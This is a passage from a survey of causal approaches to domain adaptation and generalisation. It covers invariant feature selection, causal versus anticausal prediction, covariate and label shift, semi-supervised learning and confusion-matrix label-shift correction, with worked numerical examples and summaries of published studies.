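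Iron and oxygen together predict the count better in ordinary mice, and their relation to it is the same at every dose, so the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues would choose both. Its predictions could be badly wrong if the knockout changes blood oxygen directly. Magliacane and colleagues use only a set of features that they can prove safe.

The method ranks the subsets by their error in the source and uses an automated theorem prover to check whether each is safe, in turn. The prover may show that a subset is safe, show that it is unsafe, or fail to decide. The method uses the first subset proved safe, and makes no prediction if there is none.

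These proofs also depend on assumptions. Effects must not cancel out by chance, and any independence involving the label that holds in the source must also hold in the target. The change of domain must not directly affect the label. Magliacane and colleagues call this last assumption strong but consider it reasonable for gene knockouts, where removing one gene should directly affect only that gene's expression.

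The method gave an answer for 121 of 200 simulated systems with three variables each. Its errors were lower than those of ordinary feature selection when the shifts were large, but seemed to be higher when the target resembled the sources. On real measurements from mice, with only about ten animals per knockout, it made no prediction in 170 of 1,000 cases and did about as well as ordinary feature selection in the rest. It could handle about seven variables on a laptop.

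### When invariance in the sources is enough

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024), in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, identified conditions under which a test of invariance can replace the graph. They consider representations, meaning any function of the features, such as a subset, a sum or the output of a neural network. Their theorem has two conditions:

- **Stability of mechanisms:** all domains share one graph, and any mechanism that is the same in every source is also the same in the target.
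- **r-faithfulness:** if a representation has the same relation to the label in two sources, this follows from the graph and is not a coincidence.

Under these conditions, the relation between a representation and the label in the target can be computed from source data if and only if that relation is invariant across the sources. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call this the graphical-invariance duality, because testing the data for invariance gives the same result as searching the graph for blocked paths.

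The "only if" part holds because stability of mechanisms allows the target to be identical to any source. If two sources have different relations, the target could have either, so the answer is not unique. For the "if" part, r-faithfulness implies that the representation blocks every path to the label from the mechanisms that differ between the sources. Stability then ensures that no other mechanism changes in the target.

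One of their examples is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs taken in the same room in spring and summer, which has to work in autumn. The amount of sunshine may change, but if people followed the same rule for switching on the lights in spring and summer, the stability condition requires them to follow it in autumn too. The same assumption failed when the target hospital had a new laboratory machine, so the duality makes this weakness explicit but does not remove it.

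The theorem also shows that an analyst without a graph can miss predictions that a graph would make possible. Suppose 10% of patients at hospital A are sick, and its test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. At hospital B, 50% are sick, and the test is positive for 60% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. The probability of disease after a positive test is then 0.50 at A and 0.75 at B. No function of the test result has the same relation to disease at both hospitals, so a method that relies on invariance cannot use the test. An analyst who knows that the target has A's test and B's patients can combine A's test error rates with B's disease rate to calculate the correct probability, 0.90.

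Jalaldoust and Bareinboim simulated a more complex case of this kind. With plenty of data, the classifier that combined mechanisms from two sources clearly outperformed the best invariant classifier. A classifier trained on the pooled data did only slightly better than guessing.

### Learning which mechanisms change

Changing features can also be useful without a hand-drawn graph, if the sources show how they change. In *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020) learn a graph in which each changing mechanism has its own parameter. The parameter has one value per domain, and the sources show how widely it varies.

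To learn the graph, they include the domain as a variable and test for independences, as *I-SPEC* does. If a variable is still related to the domain no matter which other variables they hold fixed, its mechanism must differ between domains. They then orient as many arrows as the data allow. Where the independences don't determine a direction, they prefer the one in which the mechanisms change independently of each other.

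The resulting graph need not be causal. For example, suppose patients choose a clinic based on how severe their symptoms are. The disease causes the symptoms, but the distribution of symptoms differs between clinics, while the probability of disease given the symptoms stays the same. The learned arrow therefore points from symptoms to disease, which correctly describes how the clinics differ but reverses the causal direction.

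In the target, the method infers the parameters from unlabelled data and averages its predictions over their plausible values. In the earlier infection example, the target's fever rate of 35% could be due to fewer infections or to fewer fevers among infected patients. Suppose the source hospitals all have an infection rate of 50% and a fever rate of 10% among uninfected patients, but their fever rates among infected patients vary widely. The method would then attribute the change in the target to the fever rate among infected patients and correctly estimate that rate at 60%. It would be wrong if the infection rate had instead changed for the first time in the target.

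Zhang and colleagues tested the method on locating a device in a hallway from Wi-Fi signal strength, which changes over time. With two periods as sources and a third as the target, it identified the correct location out of 19 between 71% and 85% of the time, while no other method they tried exceeded 49%. The run took about six hours with 69 variables. On blood cell data, the method was only slightly more accurate than a neural network trained on the pooled sources (96.8% against 95.7%). They also reported large gains on two of three digit-image tasks, but there they assumed the graph and treated the whole image as one variable.

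Treating an image as one variable avoids the difficult problem of finding its causal variables, which are not its pixels. Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, assume that hidden variables generate the image through an unknown, invertible function that is the same in every domain. In a picture of a horse, the label's causes might be defining features such as the head, and its effects might include a saddle. Parts of the background might help determine those effects.

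Ng and colleagues first prove that the label's Markov blanket (its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects) can be recovered if the domains vary enough. But the recovered variables may be mixed together. If horses become more common in the target, the classifier has to combine their new frequency with how the presence of a horse affects the presence of a saddle. This is impossible unless the part of the representation that describes effects has been identified. Ng and colleagues therefore separate the three groups, and prove that this allows adaptation even when any of the mechanisms may change.

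Their method outperformed existing ones on real datasets, but the theory requires many domains. For n hidden variables with m links between them, the proof that the Markov blanket can be recovered requires 2n + m + 1 domains that differ in sufficiently varied ways. Four variables with four links would require 13 domains, and even two variables would require at least five. The PACS benchmark, the source of the horse example, has four in total.

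### Causal features on real data

The most extensive empirical challenge to these ideas comes from Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They studied 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. Using published research and their own judgement, they sorted the features of each task into overlapping sets:

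- Causal features almost certainly influence the label, and influence in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- Arguably causal features include all of these, along with features that plausibly influence the label or that influence it and may also be influenced by it.
- Anticausal features are almost certainly effects of the label. Only five tasks had any.

In the diabetes task, where the domains were racial groups, 4 of the 25 features counted as causal, including education and former smoking. Obesity was arguably causal. It raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure was anticausal. In the task of predicting deaths in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal.

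Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for changing domains. They tuned each method on source data and then measured its accuracy in both the source and the target. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, they found:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Using all features gave the highest accuracy in both source and target | 16 of 16 |
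| Models with only causal features mostly predicted the commonest label | 7 of 16 |
| Models with all features lost significantly less accuracy in the target than models with causal features | 7 of 16 |
| Adding anticausal features to causal ones improved accuracy in the target | 5 of 5 |
| Specialised causal methods beat standard models that used arguably causal features | 0 of 8 |

The drop in accuracy between domains matters most for the theory, because a causal predictor might be expected to start with lower accuracy but lose less of it. Causal features had the smaller drop only on hospital mortality, and only because the models using them predicted the most common label.

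Invariant risk minimisation is a specialised method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 to avoid searching through subsets of features. It trains a representation on which the same classifier is the best choice in every source domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues identified major failure cases in 2021, and many variants followed. An earlier comparison on images had found that no method for domain generalisation consistently beat ordinary training.

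Causal discovery did not help either. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it. An older algorithm based on independence tests returned causes in 4 of 14 tasks, but in one of these it treated the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check whether errors in their sorting explained the results. They left out or added single features and tried 500 random subsets per task. Subsets clearly beat the full set on only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. The better subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of whether the student answers correctly.

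### Replies to the study

The guarantee for causal predictors requires the data to include every direct cause and the label's mechanism to stay fixed, and it concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large changes in the features. Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy on particular targets, and they do not claim to refute the theory. In the example with γ, discarding Z was worse on average until the domains varied considerably. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features were likewise best only after a strong shift. They also offer a simple explanation for their results. If domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best predictor for one domain is the best for all, and discarding features can only lose information.

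Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, question whether the causal features were stable. They re-examined the income, public health coverage and voting tasks, where models with all features had the largest advantage. Many of the features whose relation to the label changed most had been classed by Nastl and Hardt as causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race in the income task. For many of the other features, this relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the classification was wrong or that there were hidden confounders, and that the models with all features did well because they could use stable non-causal ones.

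They also simulated a label that depends on a causal feature x and on other features r, whose coefficients keep or reverse their signs in the target. With a single feature r, coefficients of 1, and independent features and noise with variance 1, the errors are:

| Features used | Relation with r unchanged | Relation with r reversed |
|---|---|---|
| x only | 2 | 2 |
| x and r | 1 | 5 |

The simulation shows that the ranking depends on which relations change, but it does not show that reversals like this are common. The reply also implies a practical problem for causal methods. If experts who consult the literature cannot identify the stable causes in 16 ordinary datasets, other analysts will probably struggle too.

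The study is stronger evidence against using only causes than against using invariant sets. The stable blanket, for instance, includes effects of the label whose mechanisms do not change, so the theory would predict the benefit of adding anticausal features if those features were stable. Nastl and Hardt did not test feature sets chosen using a graph and a shift set, or run the subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues.

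Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) argue in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* that a benchmark is informative about causal methods only if its misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the target. On such benchmarks, higher accuracy in the source does not reliably mean higher accuracy in the target. Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical tasks where causal methods might be useful: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

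The more recent *Adaptive-CaRe* (2026) trains medical predictors with a penalty that grows with the gap between a feature's estimated statistical contribution and its estimated causal contribution. A strong non-causal marker can then stay in the model with less influence, instead of being dropped or kept at full strength. The analyst still has to choose the size of the penalty, and the right size depends on how much the target will differ from the sources.

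## Knowing only whether features cause the label or the label causes the features

An analyst with ten features and a label must make 121 judgements to draw a complete causal diagram. Treating all the features as one variable X reduces the number to four: whether X causes the label Y or Y causes X, whether a hidden variable affects both, whether the mechanism of X may differ in the target domain, and whether the mechanism of Y may differ there. Methods that start from causal direction usually assume there is no such hidden variable, and many need only one source domain.

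Causal prediction means predicting an effect from its causes, such as using the dose of a drug to predict recovery. Anticausal prediction means predicting a cause from its effects, such as using a fever to predict an infection.

### Independence of cause and mechanism

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume that the distribution of a cause, P(C), contains no information about the mechanism that produces its effect, P(E | C), and vice versa, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. One of their examples is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of their genes. Gene sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery may be much the same in all of them.

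The assumption concerns the two processes. The variables themselves are still related, since an infection makes a fever more likely. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, give the example of one person who writes a question and another who answers it. We could replace either person without changing how the other behaves. The assumption would fail in a classroom where the teacher chooses questions to suit the students.

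The joint distribution of a cause and its effect factorizes in two ways:

P(C, E) = P(C) P(E | C) = P(E) P(C | E)

As with altitude and temperature, only the factors in the first product are independent in this sense. Suppose 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients have a fever. If the infection rate falls from 50% to 20%, both factors of the second product change. The fever rate falls from 50% to 26%, and the probability that a patient with a fever is infected falls from 90% to 69%.

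This asymmetry affects what a learner can gain from unlabelled data, even when all the data come from one domain. Semi-supervised learning trains a predictor on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones from the same distribution. The unlabelled examples improve the estimate of P(X), but prediction depends on P(Y | X). If X causes Y, P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), so Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that semi-supervised learning is pointless. If Y causes X, P(X) and P(Y | X) are related because both depend on P(Y) and P(X | Y), so unlabelled examples may help.

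For example, a disease might raise the level of an antibody from about 2 to about 8. Unlabelled blood tests would form two clusters, and a few diagnoses would be enough to show which cluster has the disease. If we instead wanted to predict recovery from the dose of a drug, the doses might also cluster around 2 and 8, because the tablets come in two sizes. But the drug could start to work at a dose of 1, 5 or 9, and we couldn't find out which from the prescriptions alone, however many we saw.

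Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the usual assumptions behind semi-supervised learning all link P(X) to P(Y | X). One such assumption is that examples in the same cluster have the same label. That assumption is plausible in the antibody case but arbitrary in the drug case.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Independence of cause and mechanism also gives causal reasons for two common assumptions about how domains differ. If X causes Y and an outside influence changes P(X), we should expect P(Y | X) to stay the same. This assumption is called covariate shift. If Y causes X and an outside influence changes P(Y), we should expect P(X | Y) to stay the same. This assumption is called label shift, target shift or prior probability shift.

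Under label shift, a predictor trained on the source usually needs correcting. For example, suppose a thermometer has an error of up to 1 degree in either direction, with all errors equally likely. If the true temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, the best estimate after a reading of 6.5 is 6.5. In a room where the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 6, the same reading puts the true temperature between 5.5 and 6, so the best estimate is 5.75. The thermometer works the same way in both settings. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore recommend modelling P(X | Y) first for anticausal problems and then using Bayes' theorem to obtain P(Y | X).

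In 2015, Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf, in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, combined the two causal directions with what changes between domains and derived the best predictor for each case:

| Direction | What changes | What can be reused | Best target predictor without target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | The source predictor, with reweighted training data if the model is too simple |
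| X → Y | P(Y \| X), and possibly P(X) | The typical relation between X and Y across sources | The average of the source predictors |
| Y → X | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | The source predictors, weighted by how common the features are in each source |
| Y → X | P(X \| Y), and possibly P(Y) | Depends on how P(X \| Y) changes | Requires a further assumption about that change |

The average in the second row is only a best guess. If patients with a certain symptom have the disease 20%, 30% and 70% of the time at three source hospitals, the average is 40%. Predicting 40% minimises the expected error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, if the target hospital is a random draw from the same population of hospitals, but the true figure there could still be 70%.

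For label shift, suppose the target's label distribution is a mixture of those in the sources, with weight a_i on source i. Then

P*(y | x) = Σ_i a_i P_i(x) P_i(y | x) / Σ_i a_i P_i(x)

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a disease at one source hospital and 50% at another, and a symptom appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. The symptom then appears in 18% of all patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second, and the probability of disease given the symptom is 0.50 at the first and 0.90 at the second. If 30% of target patients have the disease, both weights are one half, and the formula gives (0.5 × 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.79. This is the correct probability for target patients with the symptom, whereas a simple average of the two predictors would give 0.70.

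### Direction does not determine what changed

Knowing the causal direction rules out two of the four rows in the table, but it does not determine which of the other two applies. In the following example, all four situations have the same source data and unlabelled target data, but the best prediction is different in each.

Let Y be the severity of a disease and X the level of a substance in the blood. In the source, Y is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, X is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, and the best prediction of Y is X/2. The substance may be a by-product of the disease, with X = Y + noise, or a toxin that causes it, with Y = X/2 + noise. With suitable noise, both models give exactly the same source distribution. As *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) notes, linear causal and anticausal models are indistinguishable in a single domain. In the target, the mean of X is 2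 and its variance is unchanged:

| Direction | What changed in the target | Best prediction of severity at X = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | Patients are exposed to more of the toxin | 1 |
| X → Y | They are exposed to more of it, but an antidote halves its effect | 0.5 |
| Y → X | Patients are more severely ill, by 2 on average | 2 |
| Y → X | The laboratory's machine reads 2 too high | 0 |

Independence of cause and mechanism implies that greater exposure is no evidence of an antidote, but it doesn't rule one out. Both can occur together, and a new hospital often differs from the old one in several ways. For the anticausal rows, Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that one can sometimes tell from the shape of the feature distribution which part changed, if the effect has additive noise with a suitable distribution. That doesn't help here because all the distributions are normal.

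An analyst who specifies both the causal direction and what changed between domains has drawn a selection diagram with two variables. Causal direction is therefore easy to supply mainly because the diagram is so small, and the analyst still needs to know what changed.

### Reweighting when the model is too simple

Even when P(Y | X) is the same in both domains, the best predictor of a particular type, such as a straight line, may differ between them. Suppose Y = X² in both domains, with X equal to 0, 1 or 2, and the analyst fits a straight line. In the source, the three values make up 45%, 45% and 10% of cases, and in the target they make up 10%, 45% and 45%.

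The line that best fits the source is Y = 1.63X − 0.21, which predicts 3.05 at X = 2, where the true value is 4. Its mean squared error in the target is 0.49. Weighting the source examples, as in the Los Angeles trial, removes part of this error. With importance weights of 0.22, 1 and 4.5 for the three values of X, the fitted line is Y = 2.37X − 0.95, and its target error is 0.19.

A curve that can represent X² would have no error in either domain and would not need the weights. Zhang and colleagues make the same point more generally, saying that under covariate shift P(X) matters only because people usually use simple models. This qualifies the claim that unlabelled features are useless for causal prediction. They do not help to estimate P(Y | X), but unlabelled target features can show where a model that cannot fit everywhere should fit well.

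### How quickly each kind of data reduces error

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning*, calculated how much the data help a learner that has m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target examples. Excess risk is the gap between the learner's average loss in the target and that of a predictor that knows the true target distribution. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label.

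For causal prediction, the feature takes k values, and one parameter describes the label's distribution at each of them. For anticausal prediction, the label takes k′ values. One parameter describes how common the labels are, and k′ parameters describe the features, one for each label. Leaving out constant factors, Wu and colleagues found these rates:

| Direction | What differs between domains | Do unlabelled target data help? | Do source data help? | Excess risk |
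|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | Nothing, or only P(X) | No | Yes | k/m |
| X → Y | P(Y \| X), with or without P(X) | No | No | Does not approach zero |
| Y → X | Nothing | Yes | Yes | (k′ + 1)/(n + m) |
| Y → X | Only P(Y) | Yes | Yes | 1/n + k′/(n + m) |
| Y → X | Only P(X \| Y) | Yes | Yes | k′/n + 1/(n + m) |
| Y → X | Both | Yes | No | (k′ + 1)/n |

Each parameter contributes one divided by the number of examples that help estimate it. Under label shift, for instance, the source and target share the k′ parameters of the features, so all n + m examples help estimate them. Only the n target examples help estimate the new label frequencies.

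With two labels, 10,000 source examples and 500 unlabelled target examples, the rate under label shift is 0.0022. Ten times as many source examples would reduce it only to 0.0020, while doubling the number of target examples would roughly halve it. If the domains did not differ, the rate would be 0.0003.

Under covariate shift, the constant factor depends on how different the feature distributions are. The proof gives an excess risk of about

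(1/2m) Σ_x P*(x) / P(x)

where the sum runs over the k values of the feature. In one of the simulations, the feature takes four values with source frequencies of 60%, 10%, 10% and 20%, and each is equally common in the target. The sum is then 6.7, compared with 4 if the distributions were the same, so the learner needs two-thirds more source data for the same accuracy. If a value occurs in the target but never in the source, the sum is infinite, and the theorem excludes this case.

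Wu and colleagues proved that no other algorithm has a better worst-case rate for this loss. Their simulations agreed with the theory. In the causal problem where P(Y | X) had changed, the excess risk stayed at about 0.34 no matter how much data the learner received.

In the last row of the table, both parts of the distribution have changed, the source data are useless, and the learner has no target labels, yet its excess risk approaches zero. This is possible only because the learner is given the form of the distributions. If the antibody level is normally distributed in both sick and healthy patients, the analyst can estimate the two bell curves and the size of each group from enough unlabelled tests, but needs a few labels or some other constraint to tell which curve belongs to the sick patients.

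Many models do not allow such a recovery. In the earlier fever example, the target's fever rate of 35% had more than one possible explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that identifiability is a strong condition. For their simulation with a four-valued feature, they had to assume that a single unknown number determines all four frequencies for each label. The theory also requires that no hidden variable affects both X and Y.

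In their tests on images of handwritten digits, they modelled the images of each digit as a normal distribution, which is only approximately the right form. With 200 labelled images, the model identified 39.7% of digits correctly. Adding 400 unlabelled images lowered accuracy slightly, to 36.4%, but adding 5,000 raised it to 63.6%.

Adding labelled images from other collections had mixed effects. With 100 labelled target images, the model told 2 from 5 with 89.6% accuracy, and adding 500 digits from the US Postal Service raised this to 97.1%. For telling 0 from 6, adding the same number of postal digits reduced accuracy from 90.0% to 55.0%. In the theory, source data never make the predictor worse. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy, known as negative transfer, to the mismatch between real images and the normal model.

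### Evidence from semi-supervised learning

Schölkopf and colleagues tested their prediction on other researchers' published results. They sorted datasets by whether the features were mainly causes of the label, and compared methods that used unlabelled data with methods that did not.

Only one of eight benchmark classification datasets was causal. Unlabelled data did not significantly improve accuracy on that dataset, but helped on most of the others. The next comparison covered 26 datasets and used self-training, in which a model labels the unlabelled examples and then learns from them. Self-training significantly reduced error on several of the anticausal datasets, but on none of the three causal ones.

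For regression, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the smallest p-value this test can give with seven datasets). It usually made little difference on the nine causal datasets (p = 0.65), but this is weaker evidence because a test on nine datasets could easily miss a small benefit.

The researchers sorted the datasets by causal direction themselves and call their judgements subjective, although they sorted the regression datasets before analysing them. Their anticausal group for classification tasks also included datasets where a hidden variable affects both features and label. In the eight-dataset benchmark, some methods could use the features of the test examples during training, which might improve results whatever the causal direction. Four causal datasets across both classification comparisons are too few to show that unlabelled data are useless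 for causal prediction.

Jin and colleagues made a larger comparison using published results on language tasks. Summarization counts as causal because someone writes the summary after reading the article. Predicting the sentiment of a review is anticausal, since the author's opinion comes first and causes the text. The table gives the average improvement in score, with the standard deviation in brackets:

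| Method | Causal tasks | Anticausal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-supervised learning | +0.04 (4.23), 55 results | +1.70 (2.05), 50 results | 0.011 |
| Supervised domain adaptation | +5.18 (6.57), 22 results | +1.26 (1.79), 11 results | 0.023 |

The average improvements from semi-supervised learning match the prediction, but the spread is large. If the improvements on causal tasks follow a normal distribution, about a third of them exceed the average for anticausal tasks. Causal direction is therefore a weak guide to whether unlabelled data will help with a particular task. Jin and colleagues warn that the published results may be a biased selection and that researchers have put more effort into some tasks than others. The tasks also differ in much more than causal direction, since some require writing a summary and others require choosing between "positive" and "negative".

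The domain adaptation result is harder to interpret. Jin and colleagues expected adaptation to work better for causal tasks, because P(Y | X) should stay the same when P(X) changes. But they measured improvement over a model trained only on the source. If P(Y | X) stays the same and the model is flexible enough, the source model should already do well in the target, leaving little room for improvement. A large improvement could mean the adaptation was easy or the unadapted model was poor.

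They also ran an experiment that removed most of the differences between tasks. It used English sentences and a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They added noise to one version of each sentence to make it the effect, and trained models to translate in both directions. Unlabelled data raised the translation score by 2 to 4 points for causal prediction and by 38 points for anticausal prediction. However, the semi-supervised method trained the models to restore damaged text, which is close to what the anticausal task requires, so the method may explain part of the gap.

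Jin and colleagues also tested the underlying principle by measuring how far they could compress translated texts. If P(C) and P(E | C) share no information, encoding the cause first and then the effect given the cause should take no more space than the reverse. This was true for five of six collections. English originals and their Spanish translations, for example, took 2,080 kilobits in the causal direction and 2,427 in the other. The exception was French originals and their English translations, which took 759 kilobits in the causal direction and 703 in the other. The researchers had no reliable way to test whether these differences were statistically significant.

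### When the direction depends on how people collected the data

Digit recognition can be causal or anticausal, depending on where the labels come from. When someone writes a 7, their intention causes the image, so predicting the intended digit from the image is anticausal. If an annotator instead looks at an existing image and labels it "7", the image causes the label, and the prediction is causal. In the first case, a new domain with different handwriting would change P(X | Y). In the second, new annotators with different conventions would change P(Y | X), even if the images were identical.

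Jin and colleagues found the same ambiguity in question answering. For the SQuAD dataset, annotators wrote questions about a text, so the answer came before the question. For Natural Questions, the questions were people's search queries, and the answers came later. Predicting answers is thus anticausal for SQuAD and causal for Natural Questions. Researchers often combine such datasets without considering this difference, and Jin and colleagues recommend recording the causal direction of each example.

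The order of events does not always show whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. An annotator labels a photograph of an animal after it is taken, but usually wants to report which animal was there, and that animal caused the photograph. Annotators have also learned their categories from seeing animals, so their labelling rule is not independent of what animals look like. Jin and colleagues mention mechanisms that have evolved together as a case where the independence principle may fail. Clusters of similar photographs might then help to predict the labels, even though the photographs came first.

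An analyst who doesn't know the direction can try both. For semi-supervised learning, Wu and colleagues suggest using whichever direction allows faster learning, even if it is causally wrong, because nobody will intervene in the system. In one of their simulations, the causal model had one parameter and the anticausal model had three, but only the anticausal model could use unlabelled data. With 500 labelled examples, the anticausal model needed more than 6,500 unlabelled ones to do better than the causal model, and doubling the labelled examples doubled the number of unlabelled ones it needed.

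This approach is riskier when the domain changes. The by-product and toxin models fit the source equally well and learn the same rule from it, but they require different corrections in the target. Predicting well in the source therefore doesn't show which correction is right.

### Hidden common causes

If a hidden variable affects both the features and the label, neither covariate shift nor label shift may hold. Suppose a virus causes both a rash and pneumonia, and neither affects the other. Each appears in 90% of patients with the virus and 10% of patients without it. If half the patients in the source have the virus, the probability of pneumonia given a rash is 0.82. If only 20% have it in the target, that probability falls to 0.65. The probability of a rash given pneumonia falls by the same amount, so P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) both change even though only the frequency of the virus has changed.

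Unlabelled data could still help here, because P(X) and P(Y | X) both depend on how common the virus is. This is why Schölkopf and colleagues grouped confounded datasets with anticausal ones. The grouping makes sense for semi-supervised learning but would be misleading for domain adaptation, because an analyst who treated the pneumonia problem as anticausal would wrongly assume that P(X | Y) had stayed the same.

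### Features that include both causes and effects

Medical records usually contain both risk factors and symptoms, so no single causal direction applies to all the features. In *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) argue that the useful information in unlabelled data in such cases is the distribution of the effects given the causes. The distribution of all the features together can be misleading. For example, patients might form two clusters only because a clinic treats both students and pensioners.

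*Semi-Generative Modelling*, the source of the earlier example with smoking and coughing, puts this idea to use. Its model describes how the label and its effects arise from the causes, but not how common the causes are:

P(Y, X_E | X_C) = P(Y | X_C) P(X_E | Y)

X_C stands for the features that cause the label, and X_E for the features it causes. Summing over the possible labels gives P(X_E | X_C), which a learner can estimate from unlabelled patients.

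For instance, suppose labelled source data show that 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones cough. If 50% of smokers in the unlabelled target data cough, the disease rate q among smokers must satisfy 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.5, so q is 50%. If 18% of non-smokers cough, their disease rate is 10%. The calculation doesn't use the proportion of smokers in the target, as the independence principle implies. The full method estimates the symptom rates instead of fixing them in advance, fitting all the parameters to the labelled and unlabelled data together, with a weight that controls the influence of each dataset.

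The calculation relies on the graph having no direct arrow from smoking to coughing. If 30% of healthy smokers cough, the true disease rate among smokers is 33%, not 50%. The method also assumes that only the distribution of the causes differs between domains. An analyst therefore has to know which features are causes of the label and which are effects, that the causes affect the effects only through the label, and that the mechanisms generating the label and the effects are the same across domains.

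On simulated data that met these assumptions, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that adding unlabelled patients reduced the error rate by up to about 4 percentage points on a difficult problem, where even the best possible classifier is wrong 21% of the time. On an easier problem, where the effects carried more information about the label, the error rate fell by about 30% of its original value. In a simulated lung cancer dataset with eight labelled patients, adding 256 unlabelled ones reduced the error rate from 23.2% to 20.8%.

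Results on real protein measurements were less consistent. On the easier of two datasets, the method outperformed the alternatives with four labelled observations, but with 16 even ordinary linear regression did better, possibly because another protein affected several of the measured ones and so violated the assumptions. On the harder dataset, all the methods had large errors. The best results came from a version of the method that also used the fact that both relationships were negative.

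*Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (Moore, Shim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to features with more complicated causal relations. It uses a causal graph to design a model that can learn from unlabelled data, then uses that model to generate artificial labelled examples for training the predictor. Features no longer have to fit into one of two groups, but the analyst has to supply much more of the graph.

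## Adapting with unlabelled data when the label causes the features

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from a year when 0.1% of patients had the disease. The following January, the classifier flags 5% of patients. Under label shift, pneumonia has become more common but still looks the same on an X-ray, so the unlabelled January X-rays are enough to estimate the new rate and correct the classifier.

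### The confusion-matrix correction

A classifier's output Ŷ depends only on the features. If P(X | Y) is the same in both domains, the classifier therefore flags the same share of sick patients as before, and the same share of healthy ones. This gives

P*(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ | y) P*(y)

We can estimate P(ŷ | y) from labelled source data and P*(ŷ) by running the classifier on unlabelled target cases, so only the new label frequencies are unknown. For example, suppose a classifier flags 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and it flags 34% of target patients. The prevalence π in the target then satisfies 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.34, so π is 0.20. Deng and colleagues used the same calculation to recover a hidden context from its proxy.

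If half of the source patients were sick and 20% of the target patients are, each sick source patient gets a weight of 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 and each healthy one a weight of 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. The analyst can retrain the classifier with these weights or adjust its probabilities directly. For example, a patient with a source probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.4/1.6 gives 1 to 1, so the corrected probability is 0.5.

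With more labels, there is one equation for each possible prediction, and the solution is w = C⁻¹μ. The confusion matrix C contains the source frequency of each combination of predicted and true label, μ contains the target frequency of each prediction, and w contains the weights.

The method requires that every label in the target also occurs in the source and that C is invertible. With two labels, C is invertible if the classifier flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but a poor one makes the estimate less precise. With 500 target patients, the standard error of the prevalence estimate is about 0.03 in the example, but it would be about 0.22 with a classifier that flags 55% of sick patients and 45% of healthy ones.

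Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimated weights converge to the true ones as both datasets grow. They also derived a test for label shift that checks whether the frequencies of the predictions have changed. Under their assumptions, this happens if and only if the label frequencies have changed. On images of handwritten digits, testing the predictions detected label shift better than testing the images, and almost as well as a test that used the true target labels. Epidemiologists had used a forerunner of their estimator in 1966.

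*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two alternatives. One adds a penalty that keeps the weights close to 1, which helps when the data are noisy. The other finds the label frequencies that make the target data most likely, treating the classifier's outputs as true probabilities. It uses more information than a method based only on yes-or-no predictions, but its accuracy depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

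### How the correction fails

Suppose the target hospital's X-ray machine is older, and the classifier now flags only 60% of sick patients. If the true prevalence is 0.35, it flags 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 34% of patients, as before. The correction again gives a prevalence of 0.20. The mistake can't be detected from the calculation, because any share of flagged patients between 20% and 90% corresponds to a plausible prevalence. As in the earlier fever example, mistaking a change in the mechanism for a change in prevalence makes the predictions for unflagged patients worse than leaving them uncorrected.

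A classifier that returns a detailed score allows a partial check of whether the mechanism has changed. Under label shift, the distribution of target scores must be a mixture of the source distributions for sick and healthy patients. If no mixture fits, the mechanism must have changed. A good fit doesn't rule out a change, because some changes in the mechanism affect the scores exactly as a change in prevalence would.

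### Matching whole distributions with kernels

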